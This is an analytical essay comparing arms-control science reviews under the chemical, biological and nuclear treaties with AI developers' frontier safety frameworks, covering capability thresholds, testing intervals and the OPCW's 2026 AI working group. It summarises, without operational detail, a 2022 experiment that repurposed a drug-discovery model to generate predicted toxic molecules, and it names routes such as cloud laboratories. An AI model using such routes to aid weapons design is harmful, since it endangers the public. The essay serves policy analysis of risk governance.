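# How arms control science reviews anticipate dangerous capabilities, and what their record implies for AI safety thresholds and testing intervals

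## The weapons treaties, their science reviews and AI safety frameworks

Members of a weapons treaty use arms control science reviews to track new science and decide whether any of it changes what the treaty must guard against. Scientists or officials look for developments in chemistry, biology or nuclear technology, judge which could matter for weapons, and advise governments, which may then amend a list, change an inspection routine or do nothing. Some of this work goes back half a century, and the treaty bodies have made both good and bad calls in that time. AI companies have done a similar job for their own products only since 2023. They publish frontier safety frameworks, which name abilities that a model might acquire and the safeguards that each ability calls for.

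### Three regimes and their advisers

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The ban covers any toxic chemical intended for hostile use, a rule known as the general purpose criterion. The convention also has three lists, called Schedules, of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Its Scientific Advisory Board (SAB) has 25 independent experts from all regions (OPCW, *Advances in science and technology*, 2023). Members serve in a personal capacity and on rotating terms, which UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, considers one reason for the board's independence and legitimacy.

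The board advises the OPCW's Director-General, who passes the advice on to the member states. It also writes a long report for each review conference, where the members meet, usually every five years, to examine how the treaty is working. It has written five of these reports. The latest, OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023), draws on 21 meetings and workshops with 546 participants from 50 countries. When a subject needs closer study, a temporary working group examines it for a fixed period. The Director-General started such a group on AI on the board's recommendation, and it began work on 1 January 2025, according to OPCW (2025). Its final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March 2026.

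The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), summarises this wording. The ban is very broad, but the convention has no inspectors, no counterpart to the OPCW and no standing body of scientists. In 2022 the member states decided to develop a mechanism for scientific advice, according to the text reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). They left the design to a working group that decides by consensus. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie, who reports on these talks from Geneva, counted 50 days of substantive negotiation before the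 August 2026 session. When that session closed, five working days remained, from 7 to 11 December 2026.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bans nuclear weapons for all but five of its members, and nuclear safeguards are the checks that support this ban. Through them, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that the members bound by the ban do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use to bombs. The IAEA reported some years ago that about 275 inspectors did this work. Two figures guide them. The significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out, and the timeliness goal is the target time within which inspectors should detect a diversion.

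Both figures owe much to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), which the agency's head established in 1975. According to *The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation* (2014), a paper for an IAEA symposium, the group also contributed to the criteria for how often and how intensively inspectors work. The IAEA's *SAGSI on Nucleus* gives a ceiling of 20 experts and two plenary meetings a year. Carlson, who chaired the group from 2001 to 2006, writes in *SAGSI* that most members come from their own countries' safeguards establishments and that the group's reports are confidential even from the agency's member states. He calls the lack of visibility regrettable but wonders whether it is for the best, given how political the agency's governing board had become. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot check SAGSI's judgements against later events,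 as they can with the SAB's published warnings.

The advisers also do different work. The chemical board mostly monitors and assesses new science. The nuclear group has worked mainly on quantities, intervals and inspection methods, and less on identifying new science. Under the biological treaty, the member states review the science themselves, with experts they choose to bring.

### Dual use, and science that did not exist at the signing

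Knowledge or equipment is dual use when it serves both peaceful and hostile purposes. The OPCW gives some examples. Drones that spray crops could also spread a chemical agent. Software that helps chemists find treatments for poisoning may also make new poisons easier to find. A 3D printer that makes sensors for detecting chemical weapons could also make parts for an improvised one. Banning the equipment would take it away from farmers and doctors, so the chemical and biological conventions ban the hostile purpose instead. This makes inspection harder, because finding a drone or a fermenter doesn't show inspectors what it is meant for.

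This gets harder over time. The Biological Weapons Convention has no expiry date, and governments signed it a year before biologists first put foreign genes into a living bacterium. To protect it against such advances, its drafters wrote the ban to cover agents regardless of origin or method of production, so that it would include those nobody had yet thought of. In Article XII, they also provided for a review conference that must take into account "any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention".

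Broad treaty wording can make it clear whether a new agent is legal, but inspectors still need to know what the agent is, how to detect it and how to treat someone exposed to it. In its 2023 report, the SAB complained that information on a handful of chemicals that states had recently added to the strictest Schedule was so scarce that it hampered verification and protection. The same problem can certainly arise with chemicals that no chemist has made yet, so someone needs to keep looking for new ones. At the August 2026 talks on the biological treaty, the chairman, Brazil's ambassador, pointed to recent reports of AI designing viruses not previously seen in nature, and warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to understand and govern them.

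### What a frontier safety framework is

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published rules for which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, issued an early one in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original framework defined levels of capability, attached required protections to each, and committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. GovAI also traces laws in California, New York and the European Union partly to such frameworks.

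The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July 2026 is looser. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

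AI safety frameworks still rely mainly on capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability that require stronger safeguards or a halt. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For such systems, the company plans to keep up at least its existing protections, which include filters on what the model will discuss, vetting of users who need an exemption, and security controls. The threshold is defined by what such a person could do with the model's help rather than by a number, so someone has to judge whether a given model meets it. Unlike the treaties' prohibitions, which depend on purpose, the threshold depends on ability, so a model can cross it even if nobody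 who built it or uses it means any harm.

A framework also needs an evaluation cadence, the rule for when a model is tested again. Anthropic's rule is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with capability evaluations for every model in scope, so models are reassessed on the same schedule. An extra analysis is required between reports if the company publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed, or if it finds that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks of misaligned behaviour or of automating research. In the second case the company has 30 days, counted from the finding rather than from the day the model acquired the ability.

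### Five steps, and how each can fail

A science review, whether of nerve agents or language models, has five steps: scan for new developments, judge their significance, set a threshold, choose an interval between reviews, and act on the findings. This section treats the steps separately because a review can do four of them well and still fail at the fifth.

Scanning means searching for signs of something new. The terms of reference for the OPCW's working group on AI put this plainly as "what can be done now that was not possible before" (OPCW, 2026). Even careful scanning can fail if it has a blind spot. Until 1991, the rules directed nuclear inspectors to material that states had declared, so they put most of their effort into the countries with the largest nuclear industries. The exposure of Iraq's weapons programme that year changed the priorities, and Carlson describes detecting undeclared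 activity as the greatest single challenge for safeguards ever since.

Reviewers then have to decide whether a new development matters, and they can err in either direction. They may dismiss it as a laboratory curiosity, or they may mistake a striking demonstration for a usable weapon. Most new science has some conceivable hostile use, so finding that misuse is possible does little to show whether a development matters.

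Setting a limit turns the judgement into a rule, whether by listing a chemical on a Schedule, defining a quantity of plutonium as significant or making an AI ability a threshold. The limit can be set in the wrong place, or be so unclear that informed people disagree about whether something has crossed it. Anthropic described the second problem in February 2026, when it wrote that ruling out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR, an outside evaluator with access to non-public data, went further in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers models that existed on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning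 threshold by then.

If reviews are too far apart, a development can appear and mature between them. The biological weapons treaty's next review conference is due in 2027 and the following one in 2032. The chairman of the current talks has urged delegates to find ways for the 2027 conference to put decisions into effect immediately, because anything that only starts a new process then may have to wait until 2032.

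Even a correct warning may not lead to action. The SAB can recommend measures, but the member states decide whether to adopt them. In the biological weapons talks, a single delegation can hold up a text that all the others accept. When action does follow, the figure of interest is the response delay, the time from a capability's arrival to a measure that addresses it. An AI company can in principle respond very quickly, because the people who receive the warning also control the model, but it can also decide that the warning does not justify the cost of acting.

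### Hits, misses and false alarms

To judge whether a review worked, we can sort its record into hits, misses and false alarms. A hit is a warning that came before the event and was specific enough to act on. A miss is an event that no such warning preceded, even if an old report mentioned it vaguely. A false alarm is an equally specific warning of an event that did not happen in the time the warning gave or implied. The "event" may be the arrival of a usable capability or its first hostile use, and the scorer has to say which, because years can separate the two.

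A warning has to be specific to count as a full hit. Otherwise a board could avoid ever missing anything by mentioning every technology, and nobody could use its advice. In 2023 the SAB advised that developments in AI needed close monitoring, including the ease and speed with which someone might design new toxic chemicals outside the Schedules. If such a chemical were used in an attack in 2028, the board would have named the right technology five years ahead. But its advice would be a partial hit at best, because it gave no level of ability that should cause concern, no date, and no measure beyond monitoring.

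False alarms are harder to identify, because a warning that people heed may prevent the event it predicted. Guthrie observes that biological weapons did not spread over the past half-century in the way many commentators feared, and he gives the convention a major part of the credit. If he is right, some of those fears were sound and the treaty helped keep them from coming true; otherwise, many were false alarms. The historical record alone will not always show which explanation is correct. Any company that tightens its safeguards at a threshold and then sees no attack will have the same difficulty telling whether the safeguards prevented one or the alarm was false.

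There is real doubt about how far a record like this can guide an AI company. The treaty bodies work through five-yearly conferences and consensus, while the companies release models every few weeks. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in roughly the first seven months of 2026, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists revised definitions of two thresholds since the previous report. Treaty inspectors search for work that other people may be hiding, whereas a company can test its own product whenever it likes. Under the treaties, independent scientists or agency experts give advice and governments decide. At Anthropic, the company's own experts draft the risk assessment, the chief executive and one designated officer decide whether it is adequate, and outside review is mandatory only in some circumstances.

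Still, both kinds of institution have to decide in advance what counts as dangerous, with little evidence about rare events and in fields where nearly everything is dual use. The lessons AI companies can draw from the decades-long record of slow intergovernmental bodies may well differ from step to step. Five years between reviews is no model for a company that ships every month, but a blind spot in scanning or a threshold that nobody can interpret does the same damage at any speed.

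## How the chemical weapons treaty's scientific board scans for new threats

Of the three regimes, only the chemical one has a standing board whose scanning outsiders can follow from year to year, because the OPCW publishes the SAB's session reports, its working groups' findings and its five-yearly reviews. AI is a good test of that scanning. The board discussed a closely related subject in 2012, and its experts were still working on AI in 2026, so we can see what the board noticed, when, and in how much detail.

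### From question to reply

The Director-General can ask the board questions between sessions. The OPCW board's 2023 report lists one such exchange for the latest review cycle, on new types of nerve agents, a subject that the Novichok poisoning in Salisbury had made urgent in 2018. Earlier questions were about treating people exposed to chemical agents, storing samples and riot control agents. All of these questions came from someone who already knew there was something to ask. The board's search for things nobody has asked about happens mostly in its regular sessions.

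The board held nine sessions between the review conferences of 2018 and 2023. Members spend much of each session listening to briefings. At the May 2024 session (OPCW, 2024), seven outside speakers covered subjects as varied as persistent nerve agents, drones, machine learning and laboratory automation. Staff from the OPCW's laboratory and inspectorate also briefed the members. This is a sensible way for 25 people to keep up with a wide field, but it depends heavily on whom they think to invite.

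A temporary working group takes on any subject that needs more than a few days. Four of the groups that contributed to the 2023 report studied education, verification, forensic investigation, and the convergence of chemistry and biology, and each ran for about two years. The board also organises workshops with outside partners. In June 2022 it held two with European Union funding, one in The Hague on AI-assisted chemistry and one in Antwerp on the chemical industry.

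All this goes into the report for the review conference. The 21 meetings and workshops behind the 2023 edition produced 19 reports and 227 presentations and briefings. The board also drew on scientific papers, patents, outside conferences and its members' own knowledge. These figures measure effort, not how much of the relevant science the board covered. The public can't easily find that out, because the board removed its references to the scientific literature from the published text, "for clarity", and offered a fully referenced version only to member states that ask for one. An outside reader therefore can't trace a judgement back to its evidence, or see what the members looked at and decided to leave out.

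The Director-General then replies in a separate document, so governments can tell the scientists' advice from the Director-General's view of it. OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2023) is dated 22 February, the same day as the board's report, and the conference opened on 15 May. The Director-General also replies to reports from the board's ordinary sessions. OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024) came out about five weeks after the board's report, just in time for a meeting of the Executive Council, the smaller group of member states that oversees the organisation between its annual conferences. The replies are quick, so any delay that leaves advice outdated comes before the board has written it or after the Director-General has replied.

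### Ten years of watching AI

In 2026 the OPCW working group on AI traced how the board had followed AI over the years. It started with the board's 2012 report, in which members noted that scientists were sharing more data worldwide and that databases of chemicals were growing, especially those of chemicals that act on living things. The chemistry software of the following decade was trained on large collections of this kind.

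AI came up in 2017 at a workshop in Brazil on new technologies for chemical security. The workshop was mainly meant to find tools that could help carry out the convention, so AI appeared there as a help at least as much as a threat. In 2018 the board devoted a section of its report for that year's review conference to big data, informatics and AI. It recommended that the board and the OPCW's staff "should continue to assess developments" in these and related fields.

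By 2018, the board had the right technology, AI, on its list, but it recommended only that assessment continue. That recommendation gave assessors nothing particular to look for and no point at which to stop assessing and do something else. The board's next AI event in the working group's account is a workshop in June 2022, by which time someone else had publicly shown what the danger might look like.

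### The Spiez workshops and the toxicity model

Spiez is a Swiss town with a government laboratory for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. At the Spiez Convergence workshops, scientists and arms control specialists discuss how chemistry and biology are developing and what that could mean for the chemical and biological weapons treaties. SAB members attended in 2018, 2021 and 2022.

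Drug-discovery companies use software to propose new molecules and predict how toxic each one would be, so that chemists can avoid the poisonous ones. The workshops also led one such company to ask, for the first time, whether its software could look for poisons instead. The researchers changed the model's settings to find out. Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins published the result in March 2022 as *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*. According to the OPCW group's summary, the altered model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very highly toxic, including some related to known chemical warfare agents.

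The test showed that people who already had a commercial tool built for a good purpose, and knew how it worked, could use it for a bad one. It also showed that the tool could do part of the work of exploring which molecules might be dangerous, which used to take expert knowledge. People have cited these findings widely since.

A list of candidate molecules is still far from a weapon, though. Their toxicity was only predicted, and a model can be wrong about molecules unlike those it was trained on. The list also does not show whether anyone could make them, whether they would remain stable in storage, or whether they would work in practice. The working group names the traditional obstacles to making such agents: skill that chemists gain only through experience, access to ingredients, specialised equipment and supply chains. The 2022 test did not address most of these. Nor did it measure how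 much the software would help a person with little training, which is usually the basis of an AI company's threshold for chemical weapons, because the people who ran the test were professionals using their own model.

The board had been collecting presentations on the subject for years, but a company got a concrete answer, specific enough to dispute, by running an experiment. SAB members regularly attended the meetings at Spiez, so they were well placed to hear about it. However, the experiment was the company's own, and it depended on the company's willingness to look for problems with its product and publish them. Evaluators who test AI models for dangerous abilities work in much the same way.

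The board's language became more concrete after that. At the June 2022 workshop, three months after the paper, members discussed drug discovery, automation and the planning of chemical synthesis. In February 2023, the board advised monitoring how easily someone might design new toxic chemicals and find ways to make them. It also wanted the OPCW to consider AI's opportunities along with its risks. The concern about designing new toxic chemicals closely matches what the company had done, but the order of events doesn't prove that the demonstration changed the board's mind.

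### The working group of 2025

A dedicated group started almost two years after that advice. In April 2024 the Director-General met ten outside experts on AI, two of them members of the SAB. The board recommended a working group at its May session, and the Director-General announced one in July. In October the OPCW and Morocco held a conference on AI in Rabat, attended by 190 participants. OPCW (2025) lists the conference among the events that led up to the group.

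The working group had 15 members from 14 member states, drawn from the SAB, universities, and the technology and chemical industries. It had one year to work, about half as long as the earlier groups. It met informally in January and held its first full meeting in April (OPCW, *Summary of the First Meeting*, 2025). The second meeting was in Shanghai in June, at an AI centre that China runs for the BRICS group of emerging economies (OPCW, *Summary of the Second Meeting*, 2025). The third was in September at the OPCW's own technology centre (OPCW, *Summary of the Third Meeting*, 2025). Members also met online every two weeks from March to November to keep up with the news.

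The group's members heard 26 presentations: 13 from invited experts, ten from one another and three from OPCW staff. Four subgroups divided the work. The first covered chemical synthesis and automated laboratories, the second data handling and reliability, the third prediction and the combining of sensor readings, and the fourth simulation and training. The whole group had to agree on every finding and recommendation.

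Its main findings on misuse concern automated laboratories and software that helps plan chemical syntheses. The software can now help with parts of the planning that used to depend on an experienced chemist, which saves time and lowers a barrier to misuse. Some suppliers do little or nothing to check who their customers are, and some of the software is open source, so anyone can run it on their own machine. In cloud laboratories, customers send instructions over the internet and robots do the work. The group cites a count by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, of 15 organisations that run them. In "self-driving" laboratories, software also chooses the next experiment.

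The group was most worried about these technologies being combined. In principle, a person could design a complex molecule and have it made without handling any ingredients or equipment. Authorities that look for weapons work by tracking purchases would then see only some of the evidence. The group thinks the signs of misuse may increasingly be digital, and it recommended that the OPCW draw up a list of them, perhaps through workshops with experts from the member states. Its own candidates are work with toxic chemicals outside any legitimate context, unusual patterns of queries on synthesis platforms, anonymous access for sensitive requests, and rapid prototyping of novel ingredients. It wants the list to be updated as capabilities change.

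This is more useful than a general call to monitor because it specifies what to look for. But only the companies that run the platforms can see unusual patterns of queries, unless they share their logs with the OPCW or a national authority. When software runs on a private computer, the companies have no logs to share. The group partly addresses this by also recommending that the OPCW keep an up-to-date list of suppliers, pay special attention to those that don't verify their users, and try to make them aware of the risk. The OPCW can do little more than persuade them because, as the group points out, it has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

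Two of the 16 recommendations deal with monitoring. In one, the group advises the OPCW to follow automated laboratories formally, with periodic technical assessments and exercises that explore real uses. In the other, it asks for continued monitoring of AI in general and suggests assessments by staff, meetings of experts, special groups of the SAB, or some mixture. It gives no interval for any of these and names no development that should trigger an extra one. Half of the 16 concern the OPCW's own use of AI, from processing states' declarations to training inspectors, and the specialists it would need to hire. These may be good ideas, but the group had one year to cover both opportunities and risks, so working on them left less time for risks.

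The group concluded that, given the pace of change, no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient. Its own mandate had already ended by the time it published, yet it asked for neither a permanent body nor a date by which the next assessment should be ready. The group also saw a gap in expertise, because many of the breakthroughs that matter come from outside chemistry, while the OPCW's core knowledge is of chemistry and chemical weapons. Even if a board of chemists read the chemical literature carefully, it could miss the most important AI development of the year.

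### What the group left out

The group focused on developments of direct relevance to the OPCW "rather than on speculative or long-term technological possibilities". This choice is defensible because governments are more likely to act on a problem that exists, and a technical body that dwells on speculation will soon lose their attention. The group's fifteen members also had only a year to cover six technical areas, so they had to leave something out, and a report full of remote possibilities would probably have produced false alarms.

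By setting aside developments that may matter only later, though, the group gives up part of horizon scanning, which is supposed to catch early signs of them. That work falls to the board's ordinary sessions and its next five-yearly report, where AI competes with every other topic for attention. AI also moves so fast that the line between near-term and speculative shifts while the experts are working. The group describes AI systems that already pursue a broad goal over long periods, try several approaches in parallel and need very little guidance. A careful scientist might well have called such systems speculative in 2018, when the board wrote its first section on AI.

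More important for the comparison with AI companies, a capability threshold describes something that hasn't happened yet. Setting one means imagining an ability in advance, saying how it would be recognised, and deciding what should follow. The group had ruled out speculation, so it couldn't do that. It could tell governments that AI lowers barriers, but not how low the barriers would have to get before monitoring stopped being an adequate response.

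### After publication

The OPCW put the report on its website before the board had approved it. In OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), delivered on 10 March, the Director-General told governments that the board still had to adopt the text and he then had to endorse it, but that they should have it as a basis for discussion. Under a separate agenda item on emerging technologies that week, staff gave a briefing on the working groups, and 18 delegations made statements, including the United States, China and Russia. The European Union (2026) welcomed the work on AI's risks and opportunities. OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records no decision under the item.

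The board's next session was scheduled for 5 to 8 May 2026. It is unclear whether the members adopted the report there, or how the Director-General has responded to its recommendations. Most of the recommendations are addressed to the OPCW's staff and would not require changing the treaty, so the organisation could start on many of them before governments agree on anything larger. It would need money for new specialists and software.

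### Is the AI case a hit?

Whether the board gave adequate warning depends on the event. If the event is the arrival of software that can propose large numbers of probable poisons, which happened in public in March 2022, the warning to judge is the one from 2018. The board named the field four years ahead, but it specified no ability or date and recommended only further assessment. Under the strict rule that a vague mention doesn't count, this is a miss. The board does deserve some credit for already having AI on its agenda, which must have made it easier to take the demonstration seriously.

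If the event is an attack with a chemical that AI helped to design or make, it's too early to score the AI case. After such an attack, the 2026 report would score better than the 2023 advice, particularly if the attacker had used a remote laboratory or a platform that didn't check its users, because the group described those routes, listed possible signs and suggested what the OPCW could do. It still wouldn't be a full hit, because it doesn't set a level of ability at which somebody has to act. Overall, the AI case looks to me like a success at noticing and a partial hit at warning.

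The general purpose criterion makes this verdict a little less harsh, because it bans an AI-designed poison whether or not the board predicted it. But the people who have to detect the poison or treat its victims still need advance warning.

The same 2023 report was more specific about toxins than about AI. The board's members noted that laboratories could do more to analyse toxins from living things, including those not on the Schedules, and recommended drawing on outside laboratories and holding regular exercises. Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, died in prison a year later. In February 2026 five European governments concluded from samples that he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin originally found in a South American frog and absent from the Schedules. They have asked Russia for clarification through the OPCW, and Russia has circulated notes of its own. The board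 had pointed to the class of poison and recommended a practical response, though it had not predicted a murder or named epibatidine, and the governments' laboratories may already have had the method to detect it.

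## How the biological weapons treaty reviews science without a standing board

The Biological Weapons Convention has no standing scientific board like the chemical treaty's. Its members have tried several ways of reviewing science since 1980, and in all of them governments either wrote the reviews or controlled what resulted from them. Since 2023, members have been negotiating over a permanent advisory mechanism.

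### Background papers and annual meetings

For the first review conference, in 1980, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote a joint background paper on new science. These three governments are the treaty's depositaries, which keep its official text and handle the paperwork of membership. Their paper played down genetic engineering as a source of new weapons. The diplomats at the conference could use it in their final declaration, but only in words that every delegation accepted. The three governments were easy to organise and knew a great deal about biological weapons, but they were hardly disinterested. The Soviet Union was secretly running a large weapons programme, so it had good reason to keep anything alarming out of the paper.

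At later conferences, other governments also submitted papers, so a country could raise a concern without first clearing it with Moscow or Washington. But each paper gave one government's view, nobody had to reconcile the differences, and countries with little biotechnology had less to contribute.

In 2006 the treaty's members created the Implementation Support Unit, a secretariat in Geneva with three full-time staff. It compiled background papers on new science for the 2011 review conference and for the annual meetings that followed, so delegates got a single readable survey instead of many national papers. The unit works for the member states and has many other duties. It can tell them what scientists have published, but it has no mandate to rule that a development is dangerous or that governments must respond.

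The 2011 conference made science a standing agenda item for 2012 to 2015. Government experts discussed it every summer, along with other subjects, and diplomats returned to it every December. They could discuss science and promote common understanding, but they had no mandate to make decisions about the treaty. At best, they could agree on a paragraph for the December report, which a single objection could remove.

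Members failed to agree on a new programme at the 2016 review conference and took another year to settle one. From 2018 they held separate expert meetings, including a short annual one on science, which gave scientists more time to talk than before. Governments chose their own experts and could invite guests. The chair could summarise the discussion, but the summary was not binding, and the scientists' conclusions carried no more weight than before.

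### What the academies added

Academies of science did some of the reviewing that no treaty body was doing. They can bring together experts from countries whose governments are on bad terms, and they can publish without every member state's approval. Before the 2011 conference, a committee of the US National Research Council worked with the Chinese Academy of Sciences and international scientific bodies on *Life Sciences and Related Fields*. The report described how fast biology was advancing, how research capacity was spreading around the world, and how much other disciplines were contributing. The conference then agreed to discuss science every year, which was a sensible response to those trends. But several governments had already been asking for annual reviews, so it's hard to say how much the report influenced the decision.

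States have found it harder to agree on how to treat another text from the academies. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a model for scientists' codes of conduct, came from Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of 150 academies. In the October 2025 draft from the BWC Working Group, member states would "welcome" the guidelines as one useful model for voluntary use. CBW Events reported that by August 2026 the United States wanted to delete the sentence and Iran preferred to "take note". China pointed out that an earlier text had said "endorse", and would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

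### Three designs for an advisory mechanism

The 2022 review conference asked the working group to recommend two mechanisms, one to assess science and advise the member states, the other to support international cooperation in peaceful biology. The negotiators have kept the two texts parallel, even reordering paragraphs to match, and Guthrie takes this as a sign that delegations closely connect the two. A dispute over who may pay into a cooperation fund can therefore delay the mechanism for scientific advice.

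*Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the BWC* (Revill, 2023) sets out three models for the science mechanism. The first limits participation to a selected group of experts, much as the chemical treaty does. This group is small enough to examine evidence and write a report, but governments without a member on it may not trust the result. The second is open to all states, which makes it the easiest to defend as fair, but a large meeting of national delegates would look a lot like the expert meetings the treaty already had. The third is a hybrid, in which an open body discusses a subject and a smaller one studies it further.

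The working group's draft uses the hybrid model, in which an open-ended Review Group would meet for four days a year in Geneva and a smaller Reporting Committee would do the concentrated technical work. Delegates agreed long ago that the committee's experts should serve in a personal capacity. In August 2026 they also agreed that the mechanism could set up fixed-term working groups, as the OPCW does.

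### A trial run in Trieste

Scientists had already tried the hybrid in an exercise on AI, which the InterAcademy Partnership ran with the US National Academies and describes in *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*. The exercise began on 14 November 2023 with an online meeting in the open format, to narrow the questions for a smaller group that met in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024. The organisers invited 38 participants from 32 countries, plus 20 online observers. One vice-chair, Cedric Invernizzi of the Spiez laboratory, had co-written the 2022 paper on AI and toxic molecules.

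The participants heard three briefings and then split into two groups. Each group answered the same four questions about how AI could help or harm international cooperation and security. Everyone then reviewed a draft report together.

They singled out AI-assisted protein design as immediately relevant to the treaty, because tools for designing medicines might also help someone design toxins. They suggested that a temporary working group of specialists in virology, microbiology, biochemistry and AI look into it. They also noted that AI produces digital output, and that turning a design into a biological material still takes a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. Nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. Some participants worried that attention to AI might distract governments from older and more probable biological threats.

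This was a respectable result for two days' work, and it picked out one technology for closer study. But the smaller group raised many of the same points as the online meeting that was supposed to focus its work. The exercise didn't attempt any recommendations, so it didn't test whether experts from rival countries could agree on advice that a government might dislike. Participants came by invitation and spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids attributing remarks to speakers. The organisers judged the trial a success, and it probably was for the scientists' part of the process, but it didn't test the governments' part, which is harder.

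The report also became outdated quickly. The participants said that AI could not yet reason its way to research questions and hypotheses, and that protein-design tools did not scale up to viruses and microbes, though they warned that some limits might loosen. By August 2026 the working group's chairman was citing reports of AI-designed viruses. A real advisory body that had made the same assessment in 2024 would have needed to correct it well before the 2027 review conference.

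States were considering the hybrid before the Trieste trial, so the design didn't come from the trial. There is also little sign that states took up the trial's findings on AI. The general recommendations on science in the October 2025 draft don't mention AI. They encourage states to scan for new technologies voluntarily, "taking into account national circumstances".

### From the December 2024 failure to a coloured draft

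The working group's fifth session, from 2 to 13 December 2024, ended without agreement on the mechanism. The annual BWC Meeting of States Parties (2024) then scheduled two more sessions for 2025. The review conference had urged the group to finish by the end of that year if possible.

At the August 2025 session, delegates received a "rolling text" that combined work on all the subjects under negotiation. The chairman turned it into a full draft report for the December session. Delegates did not adopt the report in December and instead arranged an extra meeting for February 2026. They took the days for it from that year's August session, which shrank from two weeks to one.

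By then the draft was colour-coded. Green marked text that delegates had agreed formally, yellow marked text they had agreed in informal talks, and uncoloured text was still open. On the second day of the August 2026 session, the chairman announced that 90.6 per cent was green. That figure overstates the progress because, under the usual diplomatic practice, delegations accept each part provisionally and don't have to stand by it if they fail to agree on the whole. The uncoloured text also contained the hardest questions. Some delegations even refused in the formal session to confirm yellow text they had accepted informally, which visibly frustrated the chairman.

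### Who chooses, who writes and who reads

The delegates argued on 18 August about how often the mechanism should report and to whom, according to United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript of the debate. One version of the text had the experts write annual reports "for consideration by the Review Conference". The United Kingdom objected that saving up five reports for each conference would seriously undermine the value of advice on emerging science. Germany also wanted more frequent reporting. The United States proposed sending a report to each annual meeting of member states.

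Russia and Cuba opposed giving that role to the annual meeting, whose powers are themselves disputed. Iran was more concerned with who would see the experts' work first. It wanted the Reporting Committee to send its findings to the Review Group, which would consider them and pass its own advice to the review conference. Governments could then discuss a finding before it became formal advice.

A small group led by Pakistan found a compromise the next day. The Review Group will report to the member states annually, and the review conference will receive a compilation covering five years. Annual reporting gives the British side most of the speed it wanted. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, counts the compromise as measurable progress. But the experts' work still reaches governments through the Review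 Group. How much the group changes that work will determine whether readers can tell the scientific advice from the reaction to it, as they can at the OPCW.

The wish for political control comes partly from a concern about trade. Countries that import biological equipment and materials have complained for decades that exporting countries deny them goods they need for peaceful work. If an expert committee called a technology dangerous, exporting countries could cite its report when refusing a licence. A government with that worry has a real interest in who sits on the committee and what happens to its conclusions.

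Niger made the most precise case for representation. The draft would have selected experts "with due reflection of" equitable geographical distribution. Niger wanted the selection simply to reflect equitable representation, because the longer phrase promised only an effort. Many delegations agreed. Only the United States kept the paragraph from being settled, because it wanted no reference to geography or gender balance. Some small delegations have just one person available and told Guthrie that they couldn't follow the negotiations when these split into parallel groups. Seats on the committee would give such countries a part in the technical work even though they can't send a diplomat to every meeting.

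Serving in a personal capacity is not enough to make experts independent. The draft also asks them to declare conflicts of interest, but some delegates feared the rule would be ineffective because it carried no penalty for a false declaration. Guthrie, who has served on advisory committees, thinks the risk to an expert's reputation is enough to make people take the rule seriously. That risk may deter experts less when their own government wants the conflict hidden.

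The choice of topics matters even more for early warning. Under the text before delegates on 18 August, the review conference would assign topics to the Review Group, and member states could approve others. If approval needs consensus, a single government could keep an awkward subject off the list. The body might then answer the questions it received well but have no way to raise something nobody had asked about. Delegates agreed on revised wording for the topics three days later, but the chairman had set aside the general question of consensus because opinions were so far apart.

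That question still affected the rest of the talks. Russia refused to confirm several paragraphs, including one about a list of up to ten replacement experts, until others accepted a passage elsewhere that the chairman treated as part of the consensus dispute. At a meeting held alongside the session, people with experience of scientific advisory bodies told UNIDIR that recording dissenting views openly in the final report was often more useful than hiding a disagreement. This approach would suit early warnings particularly well, because experts are likely to disagree about a development while the evidence is still thin, and a consensus rule would tend to exclude those cases.

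### The last scheduled session

The tenth session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video address that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus within the week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He also asked governments to give the new mechanisms enough people and resources. The October 2025 draft would enlarge the support unit from four staff to seven, who would have to serve both mechanisms and the rest of the treaty.

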